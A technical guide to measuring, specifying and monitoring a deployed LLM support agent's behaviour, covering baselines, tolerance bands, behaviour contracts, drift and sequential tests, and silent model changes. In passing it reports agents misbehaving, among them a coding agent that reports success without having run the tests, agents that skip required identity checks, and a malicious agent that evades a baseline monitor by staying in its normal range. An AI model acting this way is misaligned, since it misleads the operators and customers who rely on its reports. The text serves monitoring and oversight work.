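Comparing runs by tool names alone makes an agent look more consistent than it is. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Part of this gap arises because arguments count as different whenever the tools differ.

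In these tasks, groups of runs with very similar tool order were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, while the similarity of the arguments did not predict correctness. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as the wording of a search. The operator can't assume that differences are harmless in a refund, where the argument is the amount of money. Huang and colleagues also found that monitors given the full record of each step predicted failure much better than one given only the tool's name and status.

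#### Rare transitions

Removing transitions that occurred only once makes the map easier to read, but it can remove the most important one. If the agent called `issue_refund` twice in a row in one session, a customer may have been refunded twice. Step 4 would remove that transition because `issue_refund` has other outgoing transitions. The operator should keep the full table of counts, apply the filter only to the diagram, and read the sessions behind every transition the filter hides.

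#### A change of model

Cho and colleagues built an automaton from four models' traces, and it could replay each model's runs in full. Automata built from a single model's traces could follow, on average, 96% to 99% of the steps in another model's runs. If an operator replaced the support agent's model and checked only whether the old automaton could still replay the agent's sessions, they might therefore not notice any difference.

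The probabilities can reveal such a change. Suppose that after the check, a new model pays in 60% of cases instead of 80%, escalates in 35% instead of 15%, and still replies in 5%. Every transition existed before, so replay fitness stays at 1. But the average surprise of these steps under the old probabilities rises from 0.88 to 1.37 bits.

But surprise can also fall when behaviour gets worse. If the new model never escalated, and paid in 95% of cases, the average would drop to 0.53 bits, because the agent would take the most common step even more often. An alert for high surprise would miss this. The specification should therefore store the transition counts by request type, so that the operator can compare each probability directly.

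## Writing the specification and comparing it with what was intended

A figure such as "15% of refund requests end in escalation" is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was measured. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a guide to setting targets for online services, says that a target should specify how it is measured and the conditions under which it is valid. A description of an agent needs the same details for every rate, quantile and transition count.

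### A complete entry

Here is the full entry for the support agent's refund escalations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `refund-escalation`, version 1 |
| Behaviour | The session contains an `escalate` call |
| Population | Refund requests from real customers of the 200 client shops |
| Baseline window | Sessions that began between 7 September and 4 October 2026 |
| Configuration | Model version of 14 August, prompt hash `a41f09`, tool set 12, shop policies as of 5 September, temperature 0.7 |
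| Labelling method | Rule `escalated`, version 3; request-type classifier, version 5 |
| Estimate | 15% (1,800 of 12,000 sessions) |
| 95% interval | 13.7% to 16.3% for shops like these; 14.4% to 15.6% for these 200 shops alone |
| Tolerance band | 12% to 18% over four weeks |
| Known exclusions | Replies that tell the customer to phone the shop; the operator's test sessions |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
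| Status | Accepted on 12 October 2026; next review in January 2027 |

A second analyst should be able to get the same 1,800 from the stored traces using only this table and the code it refers to. The classifier's version matters because a new one could change the 15% even if the agent behaved as before. The exclusions show whether the figure is likely to be too high or too low. Some customers reach a person by phone, so the true share who need one is probably above 15%.

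Features labeled by a judge also need fields for the judge's validation results, numerical features need fields for quantiles, and activity sequences need a table of transition counts.

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a public proposal from computer security, describes a machine-readable format for baselines. It defines a baseline as a statistical model of the normal behaviour of an agent, or of a group of similar agents, over a given period. The minimal record includes the number of events per minute, the mix of event types, the variety of tools, the cost per task and the concentration of payments among recipients. It has no field for request types or for the uncertainty of an estimate, so a seasonal rise in gift returns would look like a deviation even if the agent handled each type of request as before. The record is better suited to its main purpose, detecting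 attacks. In Sharif's example, an agent that normally makes payments of about $40 suddenly attempts repeated payments of $5,000 to a new recipient.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft itself is not a standard. Sharif submitted it as an individual in April 2026, and the August revision expires on 27 February 2027. The IETF's page for the April version lists no publication stream or responsible area director.

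### How much change matters

The entry gives both a confidence interval and a tolerance band for the rate. The confidence interval is calculated from the data and shows how precisely the operator knows the rate. The tolerance band shows how far the rate can move before somebody needs to act, which depends on a judgment about the consequences.

At 18%, the agent would escalate 2,160 refund requests in four weeks, or 77 a day, which is the most the support staff can handle. Below 12%, the shops would suspect the agent was deciding difficult cases that a person should see. Four weeks of data from 400 shops would narrow the interval from ±1.3 points to about ±0.9, but the band would stay at 12% to 18% because neither limit depends on the amount of data.

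Using the interval as the band would cause false alarms. Even if nothing changed, the next four weeks at the same 200 shops would give a rate outside 14.4% to 15.6% about one time in six, because the new figure has sampling error too. For a very large deployment, the interval could be so narrow that trivial changes fell outside it. With a million independent refund sessions a month, a rise from 15.0% to 15.2% would be statistically significant, but nobody would need to act on it.

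A band can also be too narrow for the available data. One shop has only 60 refund sessions in four weeks, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points on its rate. That is too imprecise to check a band of plus or minus 3 points, so the operator has to measure for longer or accept a wider band.

A band on a rate also doesn't limit the number of cases. If refund requests rose to 16,000, the agent would escalate 2,400 of them at the usual 15%, more than the staff can handle. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on the number of escalations per day.

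#### Who should set the band

Google calls the choice of targets "not a purely technical activity", and the same is true of choosing tolerance bands. The analyst can explain which bands there is enough traffic to check, but the people who deal with the consequences should choose among them. For refund escalations, those people are the head of support and the shops.

The engineers who change the agent should not set the band alone, because a wide band makes their releases easier to approve. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) applies this principle to programs that improve agents automatically. Such a program may propose a new prompt, but it may not change the criteria others use to judge it.

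Google also advises against basing a target on current performance. A band centred on the measured 15% is consistent with this advice because it only determines when someone should investigate a change. If the head of support wants the rate to fall to 10%, that target belongs in the intended-behaviour specification.

### Ways to write down the intention

A behaviour contract sets out what an agent must do, must not do and must have before it acts. Song's format lists the required evidence, the acceptable outcomes, the forbidden actions and the situations in which the agent should ask a question, escalate or decline to decide. Each rule has a permanent identifier that tests and traces can refer to. Every run falls into one of five classes: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention or correct resolution. Abstention here includes escalation, so the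 classes could separate the support agent's 1,800 refund escalations into those that needed a person and those that didn't, a distinction the 15% rate doesn't show.

Before a release, Song runs each test case three to five times and counts it as passed only if every run succeeds. All cases must pass for safety rules, and typically 95% must pass for quality rules. This is demanding, because if the support agent had the same 94% chance of checking eligibility on every refund request, only 73% of cases would pass five runs. But a perfect score is weak evidence that rare failures are absent. Song's example has 20 cases about personal data, and five successful runs of each would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, even if the runs were independent.

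In the same example, a prompt edit raises the overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5% but causes the agent to approve three product reviews that contain personal data. This illustrates why safety rules need their own threshold. However, Song made up the numbers, and Song's other case study tests a function that doesn't use a language model, so neither case study shows how well contracts work for deployed agents.

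#### Temporal rules

A program can check some rules without a judge. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For the support agent, one rule might be

G(`issue_refund` → F `reply`),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually", so every refund must eventually lead to a message. Each rule has a weight, and a trace receives the score

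compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules).

Suppose "check before paying" and "never pay more than the order total" each have weight 3, and "reply after paying" has weight 1. A session that breaks only the first rule scores 4/7, or 57%. If this happens in 6% of refund sessions and the agent breaks no other rule, the average score is 97.4%, which makes the problem look much smaller than it is. The operator should report both the average and how often the agent breaks each rule.

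A program can also enforce some of these rules during a run. It can block `issue_refund` if no check came before it, but it can't tell that a required reply is missing until the session ends.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial arithmetic tasks that required tool calls in a set order. In one setting, the program blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Average compliance rose for five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. The other two, which already complied well, did slightly worse. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, lowered compliance for three models compared with no enforcement.

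Every model did worst on the order of calls. Without enforcement, the models passed 11% to 69% of the checks on overall order and 86% to 98% of the checks on the number of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the order checks. These rates may not carry over to real tools, which can fail or return ambiguous results. Experts also have to write the rules for a real deployment, and if the procedure they specify is bad, an agent can follow it perfectly and still behave badly.

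#### Rules extracted from the prompt

An operator can avoid much of this writing by extracting rules from the agent's own instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a language model to list the explicit rules in the system prompt and tool descriptions. Other calls to the model then check each trace against those rules and a predicted plan for the task. The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 traces from τ²-Bench, in which three models handled customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies.

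Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the task perfectly according to the benchmark in 58 traces, but 48 of these (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. That figure counts minor and serious violations equally. By far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude did in 128 of its 140 traces. The instructions forbid this, but it often makes no difference to the result. A rarer but more serious violation was skipping a required identity check, which o4-mini did seven times.

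Sharma and colleagues reviewed 13 flagged evaluations by hand and found no false alarms, but with so small a sample, up to about a fifth of flags could still be wrong. They reviewed only two unflagged evaluations, so the share of violations that AgentPex misses is unknown. Checking a trace cost about 1.9 cents, which would come to about $760 for the support agent's 40,000 sessions if the traces were of similar length.

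The larger problem is that the prompt is part of the configuration. If an engineer deletes "always check eligibility" from the support agent's prompt, the agent may check less often, but AgentPex would no longer extract the rule and would report fewer violations. AgentPex would also not check rules the shops never put in the prompt.

#### Behaviour specs

An open format published in July 2026 avoids this by keeping the rules outside the prompt. Goyal and Troyanovsky (2026) announced it for Braintrust, which offers a platform for evaluating agents, and Basis, which builds agents for accountants. Each behaviour spec is a text file named `BEHAVIOR.md` that gives a name, a short description, and what the agent should do and avoid. Optional headings cover the intent, the evidence the agent needs, its decision, how to carry out that decision, how to recover from problems, and typical failures.

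The agent does not receive the specification file. A judge reads the whole trace and grades each behaviour as true, false or NA (not applicable). If the file and the prompt conflict, the file takes precedence and the team changes the agent. *Supervising agent behavior with behavior specs* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with a small coding agent that should run the tests before reporting that it is done. When the test program was unavailable, the agent reported success anyway, and the judge marked both behaviours false. Wang's remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt and leave the file unchanged.

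This is a tutorial with three scenarios, and the announcement gives no measurements of the judge's accuracy. Goyal and Troyanovsky recommend removing a spec once the model shows the behaviour reliably without extra guidance. For a behavioural specification, it is safer to keep measuring how often the behaviour occurs, since a later model may stop showing it.

### When a rule does not apply

A session can comply with a rule because the situation it covers never arises. The formula "check before every refund" holds in any session without a refund. If each of the 720 unchecked refund requests ended in a payment, 98.2% of the support agent's 40,000 sessions would comply, although the check was missing in 6% of refund requests. Elkoussy and Perez found this problem with a rule that every name or number in an answer must appear in a tool's result, which a refusal passes because it contains no names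 or numbers.

The NA grade solves this by removing irrelevant sessions from the average. But Wang's instructions also let the judge answer NA when the trace contains too little evidence to decide, which can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose the judge marks 70 of 100 refunds as true and 10 as false, and cannot decide on the other 20. Leaving out the 20 gives a rate of 87.5%, while counting them as failures gives 70%. Song counts undecided cases as failures under safety rules and reports them separately under quality rules. An operator can avoid the ambiguity by using separate grades for "did not apply" and "could not tell" and reporting both counts.

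### Joining the two specifications

To compare what the agent does with what it should do, the operator adds the identifiers of the relevant rules to each entry and matches the two lists. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example from the baseline window | Sessions | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and observed | The agent checks eligibility for a refund request | 11,280 of 12,000 (94%) | Watch for a fall |
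| Intended but missing | The agent handles a refund request without a check | 720 of 12,000 (6%) | Read the traces, then fix the agent or the rule |
| Observed but unaddressed | The agent escalates an order-status question | 480 of 24,000 (2%) | Ask the shops whether they want this |
| Observed and forbidden | The agent promises a refund that never goes through | About 273 of 12,000 (2.3%) | Fix the agent and contact the customers |

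The first two rows come from one rule, because an agent that follows a rule only some of the time produces both outcomes. The last figure is an estimate corrected for the judge's errors, so the operator still has to review flagged sessions to find the individual customers.

The third row usually needs the most discussion because nobody has decided whether the behaviour is good. Perhaps the courier had lost the 480 customers' parcels, in which case the shops may want to make escalation a rule. Song treats this kind of finding as a defect in the contract, for the contract's owner to resolve. If a rule and a test already cover the situation and the agent still fails, the defect is in the agent or in the information it relies on.

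Matching can also reveal rules with no corresponding entry, which means nobody is measuring them. Song's method automatically checks that every rule has at least one test scenario and one way to evaluate it. Forbidden behaviours that have never occurred, such as giving out another customer's address, also need entries, with the upper bound on the rate next to the observed rate of zero.

### Does a description become permission?

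The main objection to recording current behaviour is that it makes faults look normal. Suppose the operator enters the 94% check rate with a tolerance band of 91% to 97%. Every monthly report shows the rate within its band, while the agent handles about 9,400 refund requests a year without a check. New employees may assume somebody approved this. If an engineer then improves the prompt and the rate rises to 99%, the monitor raises an alarm about the improvement. If the operator later updates the baseline after a gradual decline, reports will show the lower rate within the new band.

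A fault can be harder to remove once customers depend on it. Hyrum's law, which Feathers quotes in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, is a rule of thumb that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its contract promises. Customers who have learned that the agent refunds late returns without a check will complain when it stops. Google had a similar problem with Chubby, an internal service so reliable that other teams began to assume it would never fail, so Google occasionally took it offline on purpose.

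Hyrum's law also supports keeping the description. If shops have planned their staffing around a 15% escalation rate, they need to know before it changes, even if the change is an improvement. Leaving the 94% figure out of the specification also would not reduce the number of unchecked refunds. The objection therefore applies most strongly to treating the measured rate as a standard, and there are three ways to prevent that.

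The first is to separate the measurement from its approval. The entry for eligibility checks would give 94% as the observed rate, "always" as the intention, and "known fault, fix due by 31 January" as the status. Only the policy's owner could change the status to "accepted", and alerts would be sent only if the rate fell. In Song's contracts, too, the status is set by a review rather than by the author. But a status field is no help if nobody acts when the deadline passes, and people reading a dashboard may look only at the rate.

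Human review is the second safeguard, and it works best if the reviewers write down what they want before they see what the agent does. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agents call a language model. One AI agent derived the constraints each call needed without seeing the code, another extracted the constraints the code contained, and people reviewed the results of each step. The comparison showed that 63% of the needed constraints were unmet, although 82% of the calls had some check both before and after them. Weng and colleagues separated the two tasks because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook what it leaves out. Similarly, a shop that sees its agent's rate of 94% before setting a target may settle for 95%.

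Reviewers can still choose the wrong rule. Goyal and Troyanovsky acknowledge that a behaviour spec is an opinion and that evaluations can't show whether it was a good one. Reviewers also have limited time, and Sharma and colleagues warn that a tool that flags every small deviation will produce more alerts than developers can handle.

Finally, the operator can set absolute limits that no baseline can relax, such as never refunding more than the order total. Measuring a violation rate of zero doesn't guarantee that the agent will always comply, so a program outside the model should reject any larger refund, just as it could reject a refund without an eligibility check. This works for tool calls with clear conditions, but not for a broken promise in a message, which takes interpretation to detect. Blocking can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping a procedure halfway can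 leave a system in an inconsistent state, for example if the agent has cancelled an order and can no longer refund it.

None of these safeguards can find a fault that nobody has recognised as one. Sharif acknowledges that a baseline can't detect a malicious agent that always stays within its normal range, and it can't detect honest mistakes within that range either. Suppose the support agent has always told one shop's customers that they have 14 days to return an item, when the shop allows 30. The rate would be stable, no alert would go off, and customers who believed the agent would have no reason to complain.

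## Testing whether the specification still holds

In a later four-week window, the support agent again handles 40,000 sessions but escalates 11.0% of them, up from 7.7%. Refund requests have grown from 30% to 45% of sessions, and the agent now escalates 18% of those requests, up from 15%. The operator has to separate these two causes because more refund requests may require more staff, while a change in the agent requires an investigation.

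### Separating input shift from behaviour shift

| Request type | Share before | Share now | Escalated before | Escalated now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Refund | 30% | 45% | 15% | 18% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | 11.0% |

Let wₖ be the old share of request type k and rₖ its old escalation rate, and let w′ₖ and r′ₖ be the new ones. The change in the overall rate is then

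Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) · rₖ + Σₖ w′ₖ · (r′ₖ − rₖ).

The first sum keeps the agent's old rates and changes only the traffic, so it measures the input shift. It comes to −0.15 × 2% + 0.15 × 15%, or 1.95 percentage points. The second sum weights the changes in the agent's rates by the new traffic shares, so it measures the behaviour shift. It comes to 0.45 × 3, or 1.35 points.

Weighting by the old shares is just as valid. The behaviour shift is then 0.30 × 3, or 0.9 points, and the input shift, now calculated with the new rates, is 2.4 points. Both splits add up to 3.3 points. They differ by 0.45 points because the extra refund requests (15% of sessions) are also escalated at the higher rate (3 points more), and this overlap counts as input shift in one split and behaviour shift in the other.

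The right weights depend on the question. With the new shares, the behaviour shift is 540 sessions, the number of extra customers staff had to deal with because the agent changed. With the old shares it is 360 sessions, which suits a monthly report because the weights stay the same from month to month. A clear report gives the rate for each type first, then the three parts: 1.95 points from the traffic, 0.9 from the agent and 0.45 from the overlap.

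Some of the rise from 15% to 18% could still be input shift within the refund type, for example if customers are returning more expensive items. To check, the operator can replay refund requests from the baseline window through the current agent. If the agent still escalates about 15% of them, the rise probably comes from a change in the requests rather than in the agent.

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, part of AWS's guidance for operators of agents, calls the two causes data drift and concept drift. It warns that teams that confuse them will fix the wrong thing.

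### Tests for different kinds of feature

A difference between two windows may also be due to chance. A two-sample test gives the probability, called the p-value, of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed.

| Test | Compares | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Counts in categories, such as tools or request types | Changes in rare categories |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Quantities, such as cost or latency | Changes in the most extreme few per cent |
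| Population stability index | Shares of categories or ranges | Large relative changes in rare behaviours |
| Kernel and nearest-neighbour tests | Embeddings of messages | Changes that affect few messages |

#### Categories and quantities

The chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all categories in both windows. For example, in the step after `check_policy`, the agent paid 800 times, escalated 150 times and replied 50 times in 1,000 baseline cases. In 1,000 new cases, the counts were 770, 180 and 50. If nothing had changed, we would expect 785, 165 and 50 in each window. The statistic is 3.3 and the p-value is 0.19, so chance could easily explain the difference.

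For quantities such as cost per session, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of baseline sessions cost less than 3 cents and only 64% of new ones do, the gap at 3 cents is 6 points. For two windows of n independent sessions each, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n). This makes the test weak in the tail. If the share of sessions stuck in a loop that costs $5 doubles from 1% to 2%, the gap is only 1 point, which is below the 1.9-point threshold for 10,000 sessions per window and barely above the threshold for 40,000.

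The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change instead of its significance:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares of category i. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. The new mix of request types scores 0.10. The rise in refund escalation scores only 0.007, although it sent 540 more customers to the staff. A behaviour that becomes ten times as common, going from 0.1% to 1% of sessions, scores 0.02. The usual thresholds are therefore a poor guide for an agent whose most serious behaviours are rare.

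PSI is also unreliable in small samples. One shop has 60 refund sessions per window, and if the operator divides their costs into ten ranges, PSI will average about 0.3 even if nothing has changed. It also becomes infinite when a category is empty in one window, so the counts need smoothing. Żatuchin recommends both PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for comparing periods, because a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the version number.

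#### Text

To compare messages, a test needs a measure of how similar two of them are. Kernel tests use a function k(x, y) for this, and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k within the old sample + average k within the new sample − 2 · average k between the samples.

The result is close to zero if messages from different windows are as similar as messages from the same window. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), an early application to LLM services, compared two sets of answers by counting the substitutions needed to turn one answer into another. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's choice of tools. Its kernel is 1 if two runs had the same type of prompt and chose the same option, and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the shares. For the steps after `check_policy`, that is 0.03² + 0.03², or 0.0018.

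Nearest-neighbour tests pool the embeddings of both samples and look at which messages lie closest together. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count the baseline messages whose nearest neighbour is also a baseline message. With n₁ baseline messages among n in total, the expected count if nothing has changed is

n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1),

which is about 500 for 1,000 old and 1,000 new messages. A much higher count means that the new messages have moved away from the old ones.

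On artificial data, ASK-NN was weaker than a kernel test at detecting a shift in the average and stronger at detecting an increase in spread. On real text embeddings, its standard p-value formula gave the wrong rate of false alarms. Shuffling the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculating the count each time corrected this. The experiments did not test a new sample that was less spread out than the old one. If an agent's replies became more uniform, many old messages could have a new one as their nearest neighbour, and the count might fall instead of rising. An operator should therefore run the test twice, swapping the roles of the two samples the second time.

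Tests on text can detect that something has changed but not what. They also react to changes in the input, since more refund requests mean more replies about refunds. The operator should run the tests separately for each request type and then read the messages that differ most.

### Large samples, similar sessions and many features

With enough data, even trivial changes become statistically significant, which is why each rate has a tolerance band. If the `check_policy` example had 10,000 cases in each window and the same percentages, the chi-squared statistic would be 33 instead of 3.3, and the p-value would fall from 0.19 to about 7 in 100 million. Text tests have the same problem, because a new greeting at the start of each reply would look like an enormous change. The kernel test also becomes slow, since two windows of 40,000 messages produce about 3.2 billion pairs, so operators usually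 run it on a sample.

All these tests assume independent sessions. Lasting differences between shops have little effect here, because the same shops appear in both windows and the differences cancel. Temporary events, such as a faulty batch of jackets at one shop, do not cancel. If they produced a design effect of 4, an ordinary test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm 33% of the time.

Faults can also make sessions resemble each other. In August 2025, Anthropic's servers began sending some requests to machines with the wrong configuration. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages were likely to go to the same wrong machine. Treating those messages as independent would overstate the evidence.

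A simple remedy is to test by shop. The operator calculates the change in each shop's escalation rate and averages the 200 changes. A program then randomly keeps or flips the sign of each change and recalculates the average, repeating this 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of these 2,000 averages that are at least as far from zero as the original average.

Testing many features also produces false alarms, as in the search for new patterns. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so testing 50 features in each of three request types lowers the threshold to 0.03%. A threshold this low can miss real changes. The rise in refund escalation has a chi-squared statistic of 46 if sessions are independent, but about 12 with a design effect of 4, which gives a p-value of 0.07%, above the threshold. The operator can avoid this by choosing a few critical features in advance and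 correcting only for those. For the others, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features, instead of the chance of having any.

Testing fewer, broader groups is a poor way to avoid the correction for multiple tests, because it can hide a problem confined to one group. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild fall in quality in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tested each topic separately did detect it, despite its stricter threshold.

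### Testing every day

A p-value is valid for one planned test. Suppose the operator tests each day's refund sessions at the 5% level. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 28 days is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. If each day's test instead uses all the data collected so far, the chance falls to about 27%, because consecutive tests share most of their data, but it keeps rising as long as the tests continue.

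A common monitoring method runs a test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new observation. In Li's experiments on data streams in which nothing had changed, this method raised false alarms in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

#### A test that allows constant checking

Sequential tests solve this problem by treating the data as a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the escalation rate for refunds has risen above 15%. After n sessions, the wealth is

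Wₙ = Πᵢ [1 + λᵢ · (xᵢ − 0.15)],

where xᵢ is 1 if the agent escalated session i and 0 if it didn't, and λᵢ is the size of the bet. The operator has to choose λᵢ before seeing session i. If the true rate is 15%, each factor has an average of 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20, and can check it as often as they like.

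The best constant bet for detecting a rise to 18% is λ = 0.235. Each escalation then multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and each session without one multiplies it by 0.965.

| Refund requests so far | Wealth if 18% escalate | Wealth if 15% escalate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $2.70 | $0.38 |
| 600 | $7.50 | $0.15 |
| 900 | $20.50 | $0.06 |

At about 640 refund requests a day, the alarm would go off on the second day. But this calculation assumes that earlier sessions do not help to predict the next one, which would be false if a batch of jackets were faulty. A more cautious operator can bet once a day on the share of refund requests that the agent escalated. With λ = 6, each day with an 18% share multiplies the wealth by 1.18, so the alarm takes 19 days. This daily bet works however similar the sessions within a day are, although a courier strike lasting weeks could still trigger an alarm.

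Four details matter in practice:

- **Long quiet periods delay detection.** After 12,000 sessions at 15%, the wealth is almost zero, and with the same bets a rise to 18% would take another 12,000 sessions to detect. The operator can start again with $1 every four weeks, accepting up to a 5% chance of a false alarm in each window.
- **The formula detects only a rise.** A second test has to bet on a fall, and each then needs a threshold of $40.
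- **Many features need a higher threshold.** For 150 features in both directions it is $6,000. Because wealth grows exponentially, reaching $6,000 takes only about three times as many sessions as reaching $20.
- **The 15% is itself an estimate.** If the true baseline rate was 15.4%, a test that adapts its bets will eventually raise an alarm with nothing changed. The operator can bet against a slightly higher rate, such as the top of the confidence interval.

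*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) extends this kind of test to allow small changes. Two versions of a model answer the same prompts, a scoring function rates the answers, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the difference. Each bet multiplies the test statistic by a factor, which is divided by e^ε so that the statistic does not grow on average when the change is smaller than ε. In an experiment that used fine-tuning to remove Llama 3's safety training, the test with ε = 0 detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of comparisons between a model and itself.

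### Silent changes to the model or the judge

An agent's behaviour may change because its provider has changed the model. Sending the same requests at regular intervals can reveal this, because it rules out input shift as the cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours, embeds the answers and compares them with a baseline. It uses a sequential method related to the betting test to combine the p-values from these comparisons.

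In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, almost every check in November triggered an alarm for one model. These alarms give the operator little to act on, since the service seems to have been constantly unstable.

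A cheaper method uses the token probabilities that some providers return. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities for the first token of the answer. In tests on 290 slightly altered models, this distinguished altered from original models with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the kernel test from *Model Equality Testing*. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Monitoring 189 services for over four months revealed between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year at the six providers with the most. However, only 23% of the services reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

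Neither method shows whether a change matters to customers. A different probability for the token after "x" may have no effect on refunds, and short requests will not reveal that the agent now skips the eligibility check in long conversations. When either method raises an alarm, the operator should look more closely at the behaviour rates.

The judge can change in the same way. If the provider updates the judge's model, the measured rate of broken promises may rise even though the agent breaks no more than before. Li proposes that the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items with human labels. The agent cannot affect those items, so only a change in the judge can alter their scores. Li tested this method by replacing the judge with a slightly more lenient model. With 200 fixed items and one re-scored for every five new ones, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset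 and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and one re-scored for every twenty, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Too few checks can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In a simulation with a much harsher judge, testing on the slower schedule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the main monitor triggered an alarm long before the fixed items did.

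### Frozen and rolling baselines

Each of these tests needs a baseline, and the operator has to decide when to update it. AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data and then updating the baseline on a rolling schedule, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS reasons that normal behaviour changes over time, so tests against a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. For example, if the shops decide that a person should approve every refund above €200, escalations will rise permanently, and a test against the old baseline will flag that approved change every month.

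A rolling baseline has the opposite fault, because it can miss slow drift. Suppose refund escalation rises by 0.3 points in each four-week window. With 12,000 refund sessions per window, a difference between neighbouring windows has to reach about 0.9 points to be significant. A rise of 0.3 points would trigger an alarm about one time in ten, only slightly more often than if the rate had not changed. After ten windows the rate would have risen by 3 points to 18%, though most comparisons would have looked normal. A frozen baseline would probably detect the rise by the fourth window.

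AWS lists a slowly rising escalation rate among the changes that monitoring should catch, but it does not explain how to distinguish such a rise from legitimate change when the baseline updates automatically. It is safer to keep both a rolling baseline, which updates automatically, and a frozen one, which changes only when the entry's owner approves a new version.

| Rolling baseline | Frozen baseline | Likely explanation |
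|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change, such as a faulty release |
| No alarm | Alarm | A slow change, or an earlier one that nobody has resolved |
| Alarm | No alarm | A return to the approved behaviour, for example after a fix |
| No alarm | No alarm | No change large enough to detect |

The monitor by Leshin and colleagues adopts a new baseline after every change it detects. This gives a clear record of separate events, but several small changes can add up without the monitor ever comparing the result to the original baseline. An operator who uses it should therefore keep the first baseline too.

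A fixed baseline from September doesn't reflect behavior in January, when customers return gifts. Comparing rates within each request type removes part of the seasonal effect, and after a year the operator can compare with the same weeks of the previous year. Before attributing a change to a release, the operator should also allow for the ordinary variation that Williams and colleagues found within a release.

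### Two changes that monitoring missed

#### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Period | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | The agent seemed less intelligent |
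| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn after an hour's pause, instead of once | The agent forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited most final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 | Coding quality fell |

The changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The bug also got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It affected only sessions that resumed after a pause, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding its cause took more than a week.

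Engineers found the causes through user reports, especially specific examples they could reproduce. They tested the prompt by removing one line at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to the prompt and releases risky changes gradually.

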